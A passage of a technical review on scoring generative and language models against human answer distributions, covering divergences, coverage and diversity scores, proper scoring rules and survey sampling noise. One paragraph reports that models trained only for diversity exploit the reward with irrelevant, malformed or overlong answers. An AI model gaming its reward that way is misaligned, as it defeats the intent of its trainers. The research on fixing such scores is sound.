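| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.818 | 0.213 | 371.9 | 0.098 | 0.179 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.307 | 2.393 | 716.3 | 0.341 | 0.456 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 0.006 | 11.191 | 707.7 | 0.214 | 0.479 |

The first four models in the table each lead at least one column. Plaid also leads on a sixth divergence, Gradient Moment, which compares the average change each set of texts would make to GPT-2's weights in training. On LM1B, a collection of short news passages, four models again each lead on at least one divergence. One of them, LangFlow, has the best MMD but a MAUVE of only 0.009, close to the training-free samplers' 0.004.

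CoBit-M has the best generative perplexity of the trained OpenWebText models but the worst average rank across the six divergences. It comes last on four of them, second to last on energy distance and third to last on Gradient Moment. Giving CoBit-M more sampling steps lowered its generative perplexity and worsened its energy distance, because its texts became more alike.

MAUVE, energy distance, Gradient Moment and JCD rank all four training-free samplers below every trained model, though on JCD Mirror-5000 is only just behind CoBit-M. The Fréchet distance and MMD rank Mirror-5000 ahead of CoBit-M, and the Fréchet distance also ranks the phrase-bank sampler ahead of it. These rankings may be right, since CoBit-M's texts overlap heavily with one another. But they show that a sampler can get a better divergence than a trained model without writing any coherent sentences.

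### The encoder matters more than the formula

The columns in that table use different features and different formulas, so their disagreements could come from either. MAUVE and the Fréchet distance use features from GPT-2-large, the energy distance uses handcrafted measures of the entities and discourse in a text, and MMD uses overlaps between sequences of three to five characters.

Franca and Tong separated the effect of the formula from that of the encoder by computing MAUVE, Fréchet distance, energy distance and MMD with each of five encoders, processing the vectors the same way each time. With the encoder fixed, the four formulas ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.997. Changing the encoder moved one model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth.

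The correlations include the four training-free samplers, which may make the formulas look more interchangeable than they are. Any two scores that rank those samplers near the bottom will agree to some extent. The term "encoder" also covers all later processing of the encoder's vectors. In the main ranking, MAUVE and the Fréchet distance both use GPT-2-large but process its vectors differently. Among the trained models, Plaid ranks second on MAUVE and ninth on the Fréchet distance.

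Jiang and colleagues give a more extreme example. They selected the quarter of a set of real texts whose average token vectors were most similar to that of one chosen text. The selection's MAUVE score was 0.956 using the last token's vector and 0.430 using the average over all tokens. They chose the texts to make this difference visible, so the example doesn't show how large the difference typically is.

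Researchers have also disagreed about which part of MAUVE makes it match human judgments. Pillutla and colleagues report that *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) attributed the match mainly to the clustering. But when Pillutla and colleagues replaced the clusters with other methods, such as nearest neighbors or a trained classifier, they got nearly the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.95. The embedding therefore seems to matter more.

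Agreement with human judgments doesn't show that an embedding is adequate. Pillutla and colleagues also tried GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, and averaged the vectors in each text. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human judgments, slightly higher than the 0.86 with GPT-2. But averaging ignores word order, so a generator that shuffled the words of human texts would score as well as the original texts. Ordinary language models don't shuffle words, so comparing them can't reveal this problem.

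Embeddings from GPT-2 might also favor GPT-2's own output. Pillutla and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Grover, a model for writing news, using embeddings from each. Grover's articles were closer to real news under both sets of embeddings, so there was no sign that either set favored its own model.

### How MAUVE and KTD respond to damaged text

Jiang and colleagues damaged real texts in known ways to test the scores. On 128-token passages, undamaged text had a MAUVE of 0.960. Replacing 13 tokens in the middle of every passage with tokens from another text gave 0.958, and rearranging each passage's four blocks gave 0.954. Doubling the spaces between words gave 0.073, and repeating 64 passages eight times each gave 0.057. With its usual settings, MAUVE therefore penalized a change in formatting far more than damage to the meaning. MAUVE's use of the last token's vector may explain part of this,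 since the replacement left the last token itself unchanged.

The researchers also compared MAUVE with KTD on sets of 1,024 longer texts:

| Texts | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Each text repeats its own passage | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Texts stitched from unrelated, predictable passages | 0.826 | 0.043 |
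| Mixture of repeating and stitched texts | 0.639 | 0.029 |

All five damaged sets have better generative perplexity than real text, but they score worse than real text on both MAUVE and KTD. The set that lacks variety across texts scores worst on both. In the last two rows, the stitched texts score better than the mixture on MAUVE but worse on KTD. The experiment can't show which ranking is right, because nobody has defined how much worse one fault is than the other.

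RePlaid had the lowest KTD of any trained diffusion model, 0.026 with one sampler and 0.028 with another, and LangFlow had 0.027. The mixture scored almost the same, 0.029, even though every text in it either repeats itself or jumps between unrelated subjects. Its MAUVE was 0.639, close to MDLM's 0.640. Either these models' texts are about as far from real writing as the mixture is, or both scores give too little weight to the coherence of long texts.

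MAUVE and KTD also rank models differently. The diffusion model ELF has a MAUVE of 0.006, close to the score for a single copied passage, while another model, FLM, has 0.253. KTD, for which lower is better, reverses the order, with 0.088 for ELF and 0.173 for FLM. In Franca and Tong's ranking, ELF-M had a MAUVE of 0.862, but they used 64 sampling steps, while Jiang and colleagues used 1,024 for ELF.

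## What do coverage and diversity scores measure?

A model's outputs can include answers that no person would give, and they can leave out answers that people do give. Most divergences combine these two faults in one number. To tell them apart, an evaluator can measure validity, the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable, and coverage, the share of the acceptable answers that appear among its outputs.

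If the acceptable answers are known, validity and coverage are both simple counts. In the survey example, all four imaginary models have a validity of 100%, because they answer only A, B or C. Given enough draws, the faithful and uniform models cover all three answers, the truncated model covers two and the collapsed model covers one. A model that answers A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each would eventually reach full coverage too.

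With fewer draws, models that spread their answers evenly score higher on coverage. Over ten draws, the expected coverage is 98% for the uniform model and 87% for the faithful one, which sometimes misses C. If each answer is weighted by the number of people who give it, the gap narrows, with the uniform model covering 98% of respondents on average and the faithful model 96%.

### Coverage when texts never match

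Nobody can list every acceptable story, so evaluators of open-ended output compare embeddings and count a real text as covered if the embedding of a generated text is close enough to its own. These methods come from image generation, where *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced the terms precision, which corresponds to validity, and recall, which corresponds to coverage.

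Most later work builds on the version of precision and recall in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019). The evaluator draws a sphere around each real embedding, just large enough to reach its kth nearest real neighbor. Precision is the share of generated embeddings that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real embeddings that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated embeddings. The researchers used k = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind. A larger k makes the spheres bigger and raises both scores.

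In a comparison of several settings of one face generator, two settings had similar Fréchet distances, although one produced good but less varied faces and the other produced varied faces that were nearly all of low quality. Their precision and recall scores showed this difference.

The weakness of this method is that an isolated point gets a huge sphere. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that one unusual real image lets a generator raise its precision by producing many images anywhere near it. Recall has a worse problem, because a generator that scatters unrealistic images widely gets large spheres, and these can contain real images that resemble none of its output. They proposed two replacements, which use only the spheres around real points:

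- **Density** counts how many real spheres contain each generated point, then divides the average by k. Points near a lone outlier now earn little.
- **Coverage** is the share of real spheres that contain at least one generated point.

If the model matches the target exactly, expected density is 1 and expected coverage is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The coverage value assumes large real and generated samples of equal size, so each neighbor of a real point is as likely to be generated as real. The sphere around a real point contains no generated point only if the point's k nearest neighbors are all real, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. With k = 5, a perfect model's expected coverage is therefore about 0.969.

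A high coverage score doesn't show that the spread is right. In an experiment in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 as a parameter that widened the generated distribution rose from 0.2 to 1, then dropped to 0 when the parameter rose further.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of these scores through simple tests on artificial data, where they knew what the result should be. The six quality scores passed between 10 and 18 of the 30 checks, and the six diversity scores passed between 9 and 13. In one test, the real data had two clusters and the model had a single broad one stretched across both, and no diversity score responded as it should. Every score also kept changing as samples grew beyond 1,000 points, and missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions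 were identical.

Some of these tests depend on a judgment about what coverage means. A model's distribution can be so wide that it includes all the real data but rarely produces samples where real data are common, and its coverage could then be called high or low. Räisä and colleagues accepted either answer as long as a score was consistent, but three of the six diversity scores weren't. They advise against using any of the scores to judge whether a model is good in absolute terms. Density, for example, is about 1 when the distributions match but reached about 200 in some cases where they differed.

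Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that real data look nothing like these tests by arguing that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. This seems right for a score meant for general use, though a score that fails the tests might still rank similar models correctly. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), which appeared two months later, tries to fix density by limiting the size of the spheres and coverage by recalibrating it.

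### Diversity without a reference

All of these scores need real examples. Diversity scores need only the model's outputs and some way to judge how similar two outputs are.

The simplest diversity score is the average distance between pairs of outputs. If A, B and C are completely unrelated, with a distance of 1 between any two different answers, this average is the probability that two independent draws differ, or 1 − Σpᵢ². It cannot exceed 1, so it hardly changes once a model's outputs are fairly varied. For example, ten equally common answers score 0.90 and twenty score 0.95.

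Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would double in that case. It borrows from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. The evaluator fills an n × n table K with the similarities between n outputs, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. These are never negative and add up to one, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

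VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

When the answers are unrelated, the table has a block of ones for each answer and zeros elsewhere. Each block contributes one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to that answer's share of the outputs. The faithful model's nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its Vendi score is 2.45, the same as its perplexity.

| Model | Expected coverage, 10 draws | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
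|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 98% | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| Faithful | 87% | 0.54 | 2.45 |
| Truncated | 66% | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| Collapsed | 33% | 0 | 1.00 |

(The last two columns use the models' exact probabilities, and higher means more varied in all three.)

The Vendi score also accounts for partial similarity. If B and C had a similarity of 0.8, the faithful model's score would fall to 2.18, because B and C together would count as little more than one answer.

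*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, the order, that controls how much rare items count. At an order of 0.1, the faithful model scores 2.93, close to the 3 it would score if all three answers were equally common. At infinite order, the score depends only on the largest share and falls to 1.67. The paper recommends a low order for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates, both alongside a measure of quality.

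On real text, a Vendi score is harder to read as a number of distinct answers. Texts that respond to the same prompt share a subject, so their embeddings are similar even when their content differs. Fifteen texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between every pair have a Vendi score of only 2.65. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran each method 15 times per prompt, and the average scores were all between 1.4 and 3.6. Such scores are useful for comparing methods that use the same prompts, encoder and number of samples. In that study, having several copies of a model debate before answering raised quality and lowered the Vendi score in all eight comparisons with a single model, though some of the drops were small.

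### Why diversity alone can't be a proper score

The uniform model ranks first in every column of that table. It would rank first whatever the survey's respondents had said, because none of the columns uses their shares.

A score D(p) that depends only on the model's distribution p is proper only if it is best at p = q for every possible target q. Changing the target doesn't change D, so a proper D must give every model the same score, which makes it useless. A diversity score without a reference therefore can't be strictly proper.

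Mistakes can therefore raise the score. Suppose 10 of the faithful model's 100 outputs are irrelevant strings, each unlike any other output. If the other 90 keep the right proportions, the Vendi score rises from 2.45 to 3.91. If the model instead phrases A in two ways equally often, and the encoder treats the two phrasings as unrelated, the score rises from 2.45 to 3.72 even though the opinions are the same.

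*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists irrelevant, malformed and needlessly long answers among the ways a model can exploit its reward when trained for diversity alone. Its method gives diversity credit only to answers above a quality threshold, which it sets for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model. It also separately penalizes excessive length and switching languages. When the researchers asked their trained model for a shade of blue 100 times, it named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original model.

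A validity threshold removes the incentive to produce nonsense, but it doesn't make the score reflect the target's proportions. Even with a perfect validity check, the uniform model scores highest on the survey question.

### Counting answers that differ in meaning

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) check the quality of answers and judge whether they differ in meaning. They wrote 100 prompts that should produce varied answers and took another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sample ten answers per prompt and count how many are distinct, treating two answers as the same unless someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other. For example, a story retold with new character names doesn't count as a second story.

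The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 according to the main text, but on 71% according to the appendix. Errors at this rate can distort the count considerably. The benchmark compares each new answer with one example from every existing group and starts a new group if none match. If the classifier were wrong on one pair in five, independently each time, ten paraphrases of one answer would count as about 2.0 distinct answers on average, and ten different answers as about 5.5.

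Real errors are probably less regular than that, since the most varied model averaged 6.74 distinct answers. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 and Claude 3 Opus 2.04, and a gap that size near the bottom of the scale may mean little. Larger gaps are more convincing, such as the one between the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which averaged 5.66, and the 27-billion-parameter version, which averaged 3.03. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier.

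A second score, utility, also accounts for quality. A reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) grades each answer from 1 to 10, and repeats get zero. Each successive answer has 0.8 times the weight of the previous one, because a user may stop asking. Ten different perfect answers score 10, while the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers but had a utility of 2.81, while GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and had a utility of 3.27. Much of the smaller model's variety apparently came from answers that weren't very good.

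### Using people as the yardstick

Utility still rewards as much variety as possible. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models with people by asking eight of the authors to answer the 100 prompts they had written. The eight people named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023, while the five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Three leading models of the time gave less varied answers than the eight authors, but roughly matched them when the researchers kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

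Zhang and colleagues treat the eight people's answers as a lower limit on human variety because all eight worked or studied at the same institution. They also ask whether a model should imitate a crowd at all, since any one person would probably recommend the same car every time.

A human level of diversity is a better goal than the maximum, but reaching it doesn't show that the distributions match. A model that answered A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60% would have a Vendi score of 2.45, the same as the respondents', because the score measures how spread out the answers are, regardless of which ones are most common.

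### Testing the measures

These scores need checking even as measures of spread. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked five experts to make pairwise comparisons of the diversity of research proposals written by language models. The Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87% of cases, average pairwise cosine distance in 81%, and a measure based on distance from the group's average embedding in 82%. Guessing would give 50%, so all three scores capture something that people recognize as diversity. The differences between them are modest.

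Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on collections whose diversity they controlled, so they didn't need human judgments. They tested three components of diversity: how many categories the items cover, how evenly the items are spread across the categories, and how different the categories are. For each component, they made sequences of five collections of 10,000 items, changing only that component, and checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order.

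On simulated embeddings, six measures did this almost perfectly for all three components, including the Vendi score and mean pairwise distance. On Wikipedia sentences, none did. The best was Graph Entropy, which is computed from a graph linking the embeddings. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for Vendi. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, scored about half as high as it had on simulated data, and its results depended heavily on the encoder. Su and colleagues advise against using it.

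No measure responded to one component alone, so an evaluator can't tell from a higher score whether a model covers more topics or just spreads its answers more evenly. Under the benchmark's definition, a more even collection is more diverse, so a measure that passes this part of the test will score the uniform model above the faithful one whenever the target is uneven. That ranking suits someone choosing training data but is wrong for a pollster.

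### Three kinds of score on the same models

Sorensen and colleagues scored the same models by likelihood, by the number of distinct valid answers and by distance from known distributions. Their collection, Spectrum Suite, contains over 90 tasks built from more than 40 data sources. Each example is a description followed by several outputs from one source, such as one person's answers to survey questions or draws from a random distribution.

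They first compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning made all three kinds of score worse in most cases.

The researchers measured likelihood using the log loss on each output, given the description and the earlier outputs. They tried three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and kept the best one. On multiple-choice tasks, instruction tuning increased the loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, and in 11 of 25 for Llama. On free text, it increased the loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and reduced it in two.

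Measuring only accuracy would have hidden most of this. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that it gave to a person's real answer fell from 22% to under 2%, because the tuned model was far too confident when it was wrong.

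On eight tests of general ability that also included examples in the prompt, instruction tuning improved accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in two, so the models hadn't simply become worse at learning from examples.

**Distinct valid answers.** For 22 tasks, a program could check whether an output was valid. The researchers drew 100 outputs per task at a temperature of 1 and counted the valid ones, excluding exact duplicates, to get what they call the yield. Given only a description, the instruction-tuned models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time, but their average yield was just five or six for Gemma and Qwen, and 24 for Llama. The pretrained models' outputs were more varied, but fewer than 20% were valid.

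Seven datasets, most of them records of how people responded, had a known share for each answer. To measure how far a model was from those shares, the researchers rescaled its probabilities for the allowed answers to add up to one. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Instruction tuning increased the divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons, all except Llama on draws from an urn. On questions from global opinion surveys, Gemma's divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270.

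One would expect this result from training that rewards single outputs, because such training favors repetition. Part of the narrowing seems to happen very early in a response. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, finds that base models start with many plausible continuations, while tuned models concentrate their probability from the first tokens. Both kinds of model narrow further as the text gets longer, so tuning isn't the only cause.

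### What Spectrum Tuning changed

Sorensen and colleagues then trained new versions of the models to fit distributions, using a method called Spectrum Tuning. It starts from the pretrained model and makes one pass through about 39,000 examples from Spectrum Suite. Each example lists outputs in random order, and training minimizes the model's log loss on the outputs alone. A fifth of the examples have no task description, so the model must sometimes infer the task from the outputs.

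The training never states the right percentages. It doesn't need to, because the log score is strictly proper. The researchers kept whole data sources out of training and used them for testing. These are the averages over all three models:

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, multiple choice | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Loss, free text | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
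| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Yield, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Yield, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Yield, description and examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

(Losses are relative to the Spectrum-tuned models. Higher is better for yield only.)

The largest gain is in yield when the models are given only a description, because more than 60% of the Spectrum-tuned models' outputs were valid and about half of their outputs were unique. Raising the temperature didn't let the other models match this yield, even when the researchers chose the best of eight temperatures for each model.

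The type of training data mattered as well as the method. When the researchers trained on 3,900 examples of ordinary tasks with correct answers, yield from a description was 12.7 and the divergence was 0.111. The same number of examples from Spectrum Suite gave a yield of 21.8 and a divergence of 0.086.

Exact matching counts two wordings of one idea as two answers, so the researchers also ran a human evaluation of Gemma on 200 open-ended prompts. Annotators judged whether each answer was valid, and the researchers used NoveltyBench's classifier to determine whether two answers were the same. On the 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, the Spectrum-tuned model had a higher yield than both the pretrained model with examples and the instruction-tuned model. On the other 100, it did about as well as the pretrained model, and both beat the instruction-tuned model. Many of those prompts set precise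 requirements, such as answering in five words, which the Spectrum-tuned model often failed to meet. It also did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability.

### Where the three scores agree

Instruction-tuned models rank last by a wide margin on loss, on divergence, and, when the prompt includes examples, on yield, so all three families of score can reveal a collapse this severe. The scores are less consistent on the smaller difference between pretrained and Spectrum-tuned models, which have the same average loss on free text but different yields.

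Given only a description, instruction-tuned models rank above pretrained ones on yield but far below them on divergence. The rankings differ because divergence is calculated after rescaling the probabilities of the allowed answers, which removes any probability the model put on invalid ones. In the divergence tests, pretrained models put only about half of their probability on allowed answers, while spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% there. A pollster who reads the probabilities of A, B and C can do the same rescaling, but someone who samples from the model will see the invalid answers.

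The scores disagree more in one of the paper's variations. Spectrum Tuning uses a few special tokens to mark the parts of an example, and the researchers tried giving these tokens different starting embeddings. Average divergence improved from 0.069 to 0.063, the best of any version they tested, but the multiple-choice loss rose by 43% and yield from a description fell from 36.7 to 28.0. An evaluator would have chosen this version based on divergence alone but rejected it based on either of the other scores.

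## How much data does a valid comparison need?

An evaluator can usually only estimate the target from a finite number of respondents. If 100 people answer the 60/30/10 question, they might split 57/34/9, and a perfect model would then look wrong by four percentage points. Drawing too few samples from the model causes a similar problem, but the sampling error from respondents remains even when the model's probabilities are known exactly. This error gives a perfect model a distance above zero, and under some distance measures it also ranks a worse model ahead of the perfect one.

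### The distance a perfect model would show

The noise floor is the total variation, or half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, that a perfect model shows on average. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, use a formula for it:

floor ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) Σ √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

With n respondents, each observed share has a standard deviation of √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/n), and the average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. For the 60/30/10 question, the formula reduces to about 0.5/√n, so a perfect model's average distance is about 0.09 with 30 respondents, 0.05 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000. Lowering this floor to 0.01 would take about 2,500 respondents. If the evaluator also estimates the model's shares from 100 draws, the floor with 100 respondents rises to 0.07.

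Adding questions doesn't lower the floor, because distances can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel. The average distance over a thousand questions with 100 respondents each is still about 0.05.

Subtracting the floor from the observed distance is only a rough correction. The truncated model's true distance is 0.10. With 30 respondents, its observed distance averages 0.13, and subtracting the floor of 0.09 leaves 0.04, less than half the true distance. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that their subtraction over-corrects. With squared distances, the true value and the sampling noise add exactly in expectation, so the variance correction for model draws also works for respondents. With 30 respondents, the truncated model's expected squared distance is its true value of 0.015 plus 0.018 of sampling noise.

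### Distances that rank the wrong model first

The next table gives the expected total variation between each model's exact probabilities and the shares observed in a survey.

| Model | 1 respondent | 3 | 10 | 100 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Truncated | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
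| Collapsed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With one respondent per question, the collapsed model scores best. The observed distribution puts 100% on that person's answer, so total variation is one minus the probability the model gave that answer, which is the improper linear score again. The truncated model scores better than the faithful one with up to four respondents per question. The two are almost tied at five, and the faithful model scores better with more than five.

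On a yes/no question, the error arises because the median of the observed shares minimizes average absolute error, while the true probability is their mean. If 10% of people would say yes, more than half of all six-person samples contain no yes, so the best-scoring model gives yes a probability of zero. With seven people, the median sample contains one yes, so the best-scoring model gives yes a probability of 14%.

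*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proves that no sample size is large enough for every target when models are scored by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. For any number of observations, there is some target with varied answers for which the best-scoring model always gives the same answer. On a yes/no question, where Wasserstein distance equals total variation, the best-scoring model with 100 respondents never gives an answer that fewer than about 0.7% of people hold.

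Jensen–Shannon divergence has a milder version of the fault. If the true split is 60/40 and each question has one respondent, the best-scoring prediction is about 66/34. With ten respondents per question, it is about 60.5/39.5.

These biases shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the noise floor, which shrinks with 1/√n, so with several hundred respondents per question, noise is usually the bigger problem. The bias matters most in datasets with many items but only a few human labels per item. Collecting more items of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

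### Divergences that stay valid with few respondents

Climate scientists face the same task when they compare a model's simulated temperatures with a few decades of observations. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) defines a divergence as k-proper if its expected value, measured against k observations, is lowest when the model's distribution is the true one. A divergence is asymptotically proper if this holds only as k approaches infinity.

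Every divergence derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k. The divergence between a model and the observed frequencies equals the model's average loss on the observations minus a term that depends only on the observations. That term is the same for every model, so it can't change a ranking, and the average loss is proper even with a single observation. The observations don't have to be independent, as long as each comes from the same distribution.

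The squared distance passes, and so does the KL divergence Σ q̂ᵢ log(q̂ᵢ/pᵢ), where q̂ᵢ is the observed share of answer i and pᵢ is the model's probability for it. The paper prints the formula with the two distributions swapped, but only the version given here comes from the log score. The swapped version is infinite whenever the model gives a nonzero probability to an answer that nobody in the sample gave. For the faithful model, this happens in 37% of ten-person samples.

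Several popular distances are only asymptotically proper, meaning that the true distribution is sure to get the best expected score only as the number of observations grows without limit. For example, if the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always predicts ½ has an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.25 from a single observation, while the true distribution has 0.33, which is worse. In simulations by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, a few evenly spaced points scored better than the true distribution with up to 25 observations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, failed similarly with up to five. Under the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, a forecast of 10% scored better than the true 25% with one, two, five, six or ten observations. Because it is hard to know in advance how much data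 is enough, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend divergences that are valid for any number of observations.

### The ranked probability score for ordered answers

People choose the Wasserstein distance for a good reason: it takes account of how far apart answers are. The ranked probability score does this too, and it is proper. Write P_k for the model's probability of an answer at or below option k. The loss for a respondent who answers y is

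RPS(p, y) = Σ (P_k − 1{y ≤ k})²

where 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the respondent's answer is at or below k and 0 otherwise. Each term is a squared error on a yes/no question ("is the answer at or below k?"), and a sum of proper scores is proper. If a respondent answers B, the faithful model's loss is 0.6² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.37.

When the continuous ranked probability score is applied to ordered categories, its divergence is the Cramér distance. This differs from the Wasserstein distance only in squaring the gaps between cumulative probabilities before adding them. Bellemare and colleagues prove that squaring the gaps removes the bias and that no other power does.

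With A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale, the four models compare as follows:

| Model | Wasserstein, population | Wasserstein, 1 respondent | RPS divergence, population | RPS, 1 respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.330 |
| Truncated | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.126 | 0.456 |
| Collapsed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.170 | 0.500 |

With one respondent, the ranked probability score rises by 0.33 for every model, so their order doesn't change. Under the Wasserstein distance, the collapsed model moves from joint last to first, because the model that scores best against single respondents always gives the median answer. If 40% of people answer A, 20% B and 40% C, the best-scoring model always answers B, even though the fewest people chose it.

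The bias also appeared in training. When Bellemare and colleagues trained a network to predict a song's release year, training on the Cramér distance produced a lower Wasserstein loss than training on the Wasserstein loss itself.

The ranked probability score doesn't suit every question, because it treats each step on the scale as equally large and "don't know" has no natural place on the scale. For unordered options, the Brier score is better.

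### Small subgroups

A national survey with thousands of respondents may still provide little data on a particular group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that one wave of a major US panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. They compared eight language models with Pew data on every group of at least 20 people defined by one, two or three attributes. On a question with four equally popular answers, even a perfect simulator would differ from a group of 20 by a total variation of about 0.15 because of sampling error.

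The noise was measured directly by splitting each group of 40 or more people into random halves and computing the distance between the halves. This distance averaged 0.079 for groups with one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 0.212 to 0.269 over the same range, so much of the apparent increase in difficulty could be noise. However, the split-half distances overstate the noise in the model's error, because each half has only half the people and both halves are noisy. They are about twice the distance a perfect simulator would show against the full group.

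Ignoring sampling noise can produce a false finding. In the raw data, the models seemed worst at predicting unusual groups such as Republican atheists, as earlier work had predicted. But unusual groups are also small, so their measured error includes more noise. An estimated 0.099 of the 0.277 error for Republican atheists came from sampling noise, and after this correction, unusual groups no longer had higher error. The correction is not enough evidence by itself, because it subtracts too much, especially in the smallest groups. Stronger evidence comes from groups of at least 100, where noise matters much less and unusual groups also didn't have higher error.

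Evaluators can often estimate the target better without collecting new data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulates only about 100 respondents per question but estimates the human distributions from the full survey datasets. Evaluators can also pool several years of a survey, but this risks mixing different targets. Erhardt, Czado and Thorarinsdottir (2017) face this trade-off with climate data in *Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity*. They choose the length of their time windows by detecting when the mean or variance changes.

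When a study reports correlations, sampling noise sets a ceiling on the score, the equivalent of a noise floor. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) splits each society's respondents in half, correlates the two sets of averages across societies, and projects the result to the full sample. About a fifth of the variance between societies was sampling noise, so even a perfect model would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.90.

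### Survey weights

Surveys give more weight to people from groups that the sample underrepresents. The weighted shares are a better estimate of the population, but they are noisier, because a few heavily weighted people can move them. Kish's formula gives the effective number of respondents, where w is each person's weight:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If half of 100 respondents have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3, the effective number of respondents is 80. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that weighting reduced the effective number by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 on average, so 100 respondents counted as 50 to 56. That should raise the noise floor by 34% to 41%. Yet they also report that the weighted halves of real groups differed by only 1% to 2% more than the unweighted formula predicts, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Splitting the weighted sample is a safer way to find the floor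 than either formula.

### Testing whether a mismatch could be chance

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, argue that a raw distance means little without a baseline, and propose a significance test. The test pools the human and model answers to a question, reassigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and measures how much the groups differ. Repeating this many times shows what differences chance alone produces. The p-value is the share of these differences that exceed the one observed between the human and model answers.

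The researchers applied the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, prompting it to answer 498 questions that divide Americans as a member of various demographic groups. For every group, the test rejected a match on at least 75% of the questions at the 5% level. A perfect model would fail on about 25 questions (5%), so chance can't explain this result.

They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which isn't k-proper. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem in a test, which only checks whether a distance is larger than expected by chance and doesn't rank models by it.

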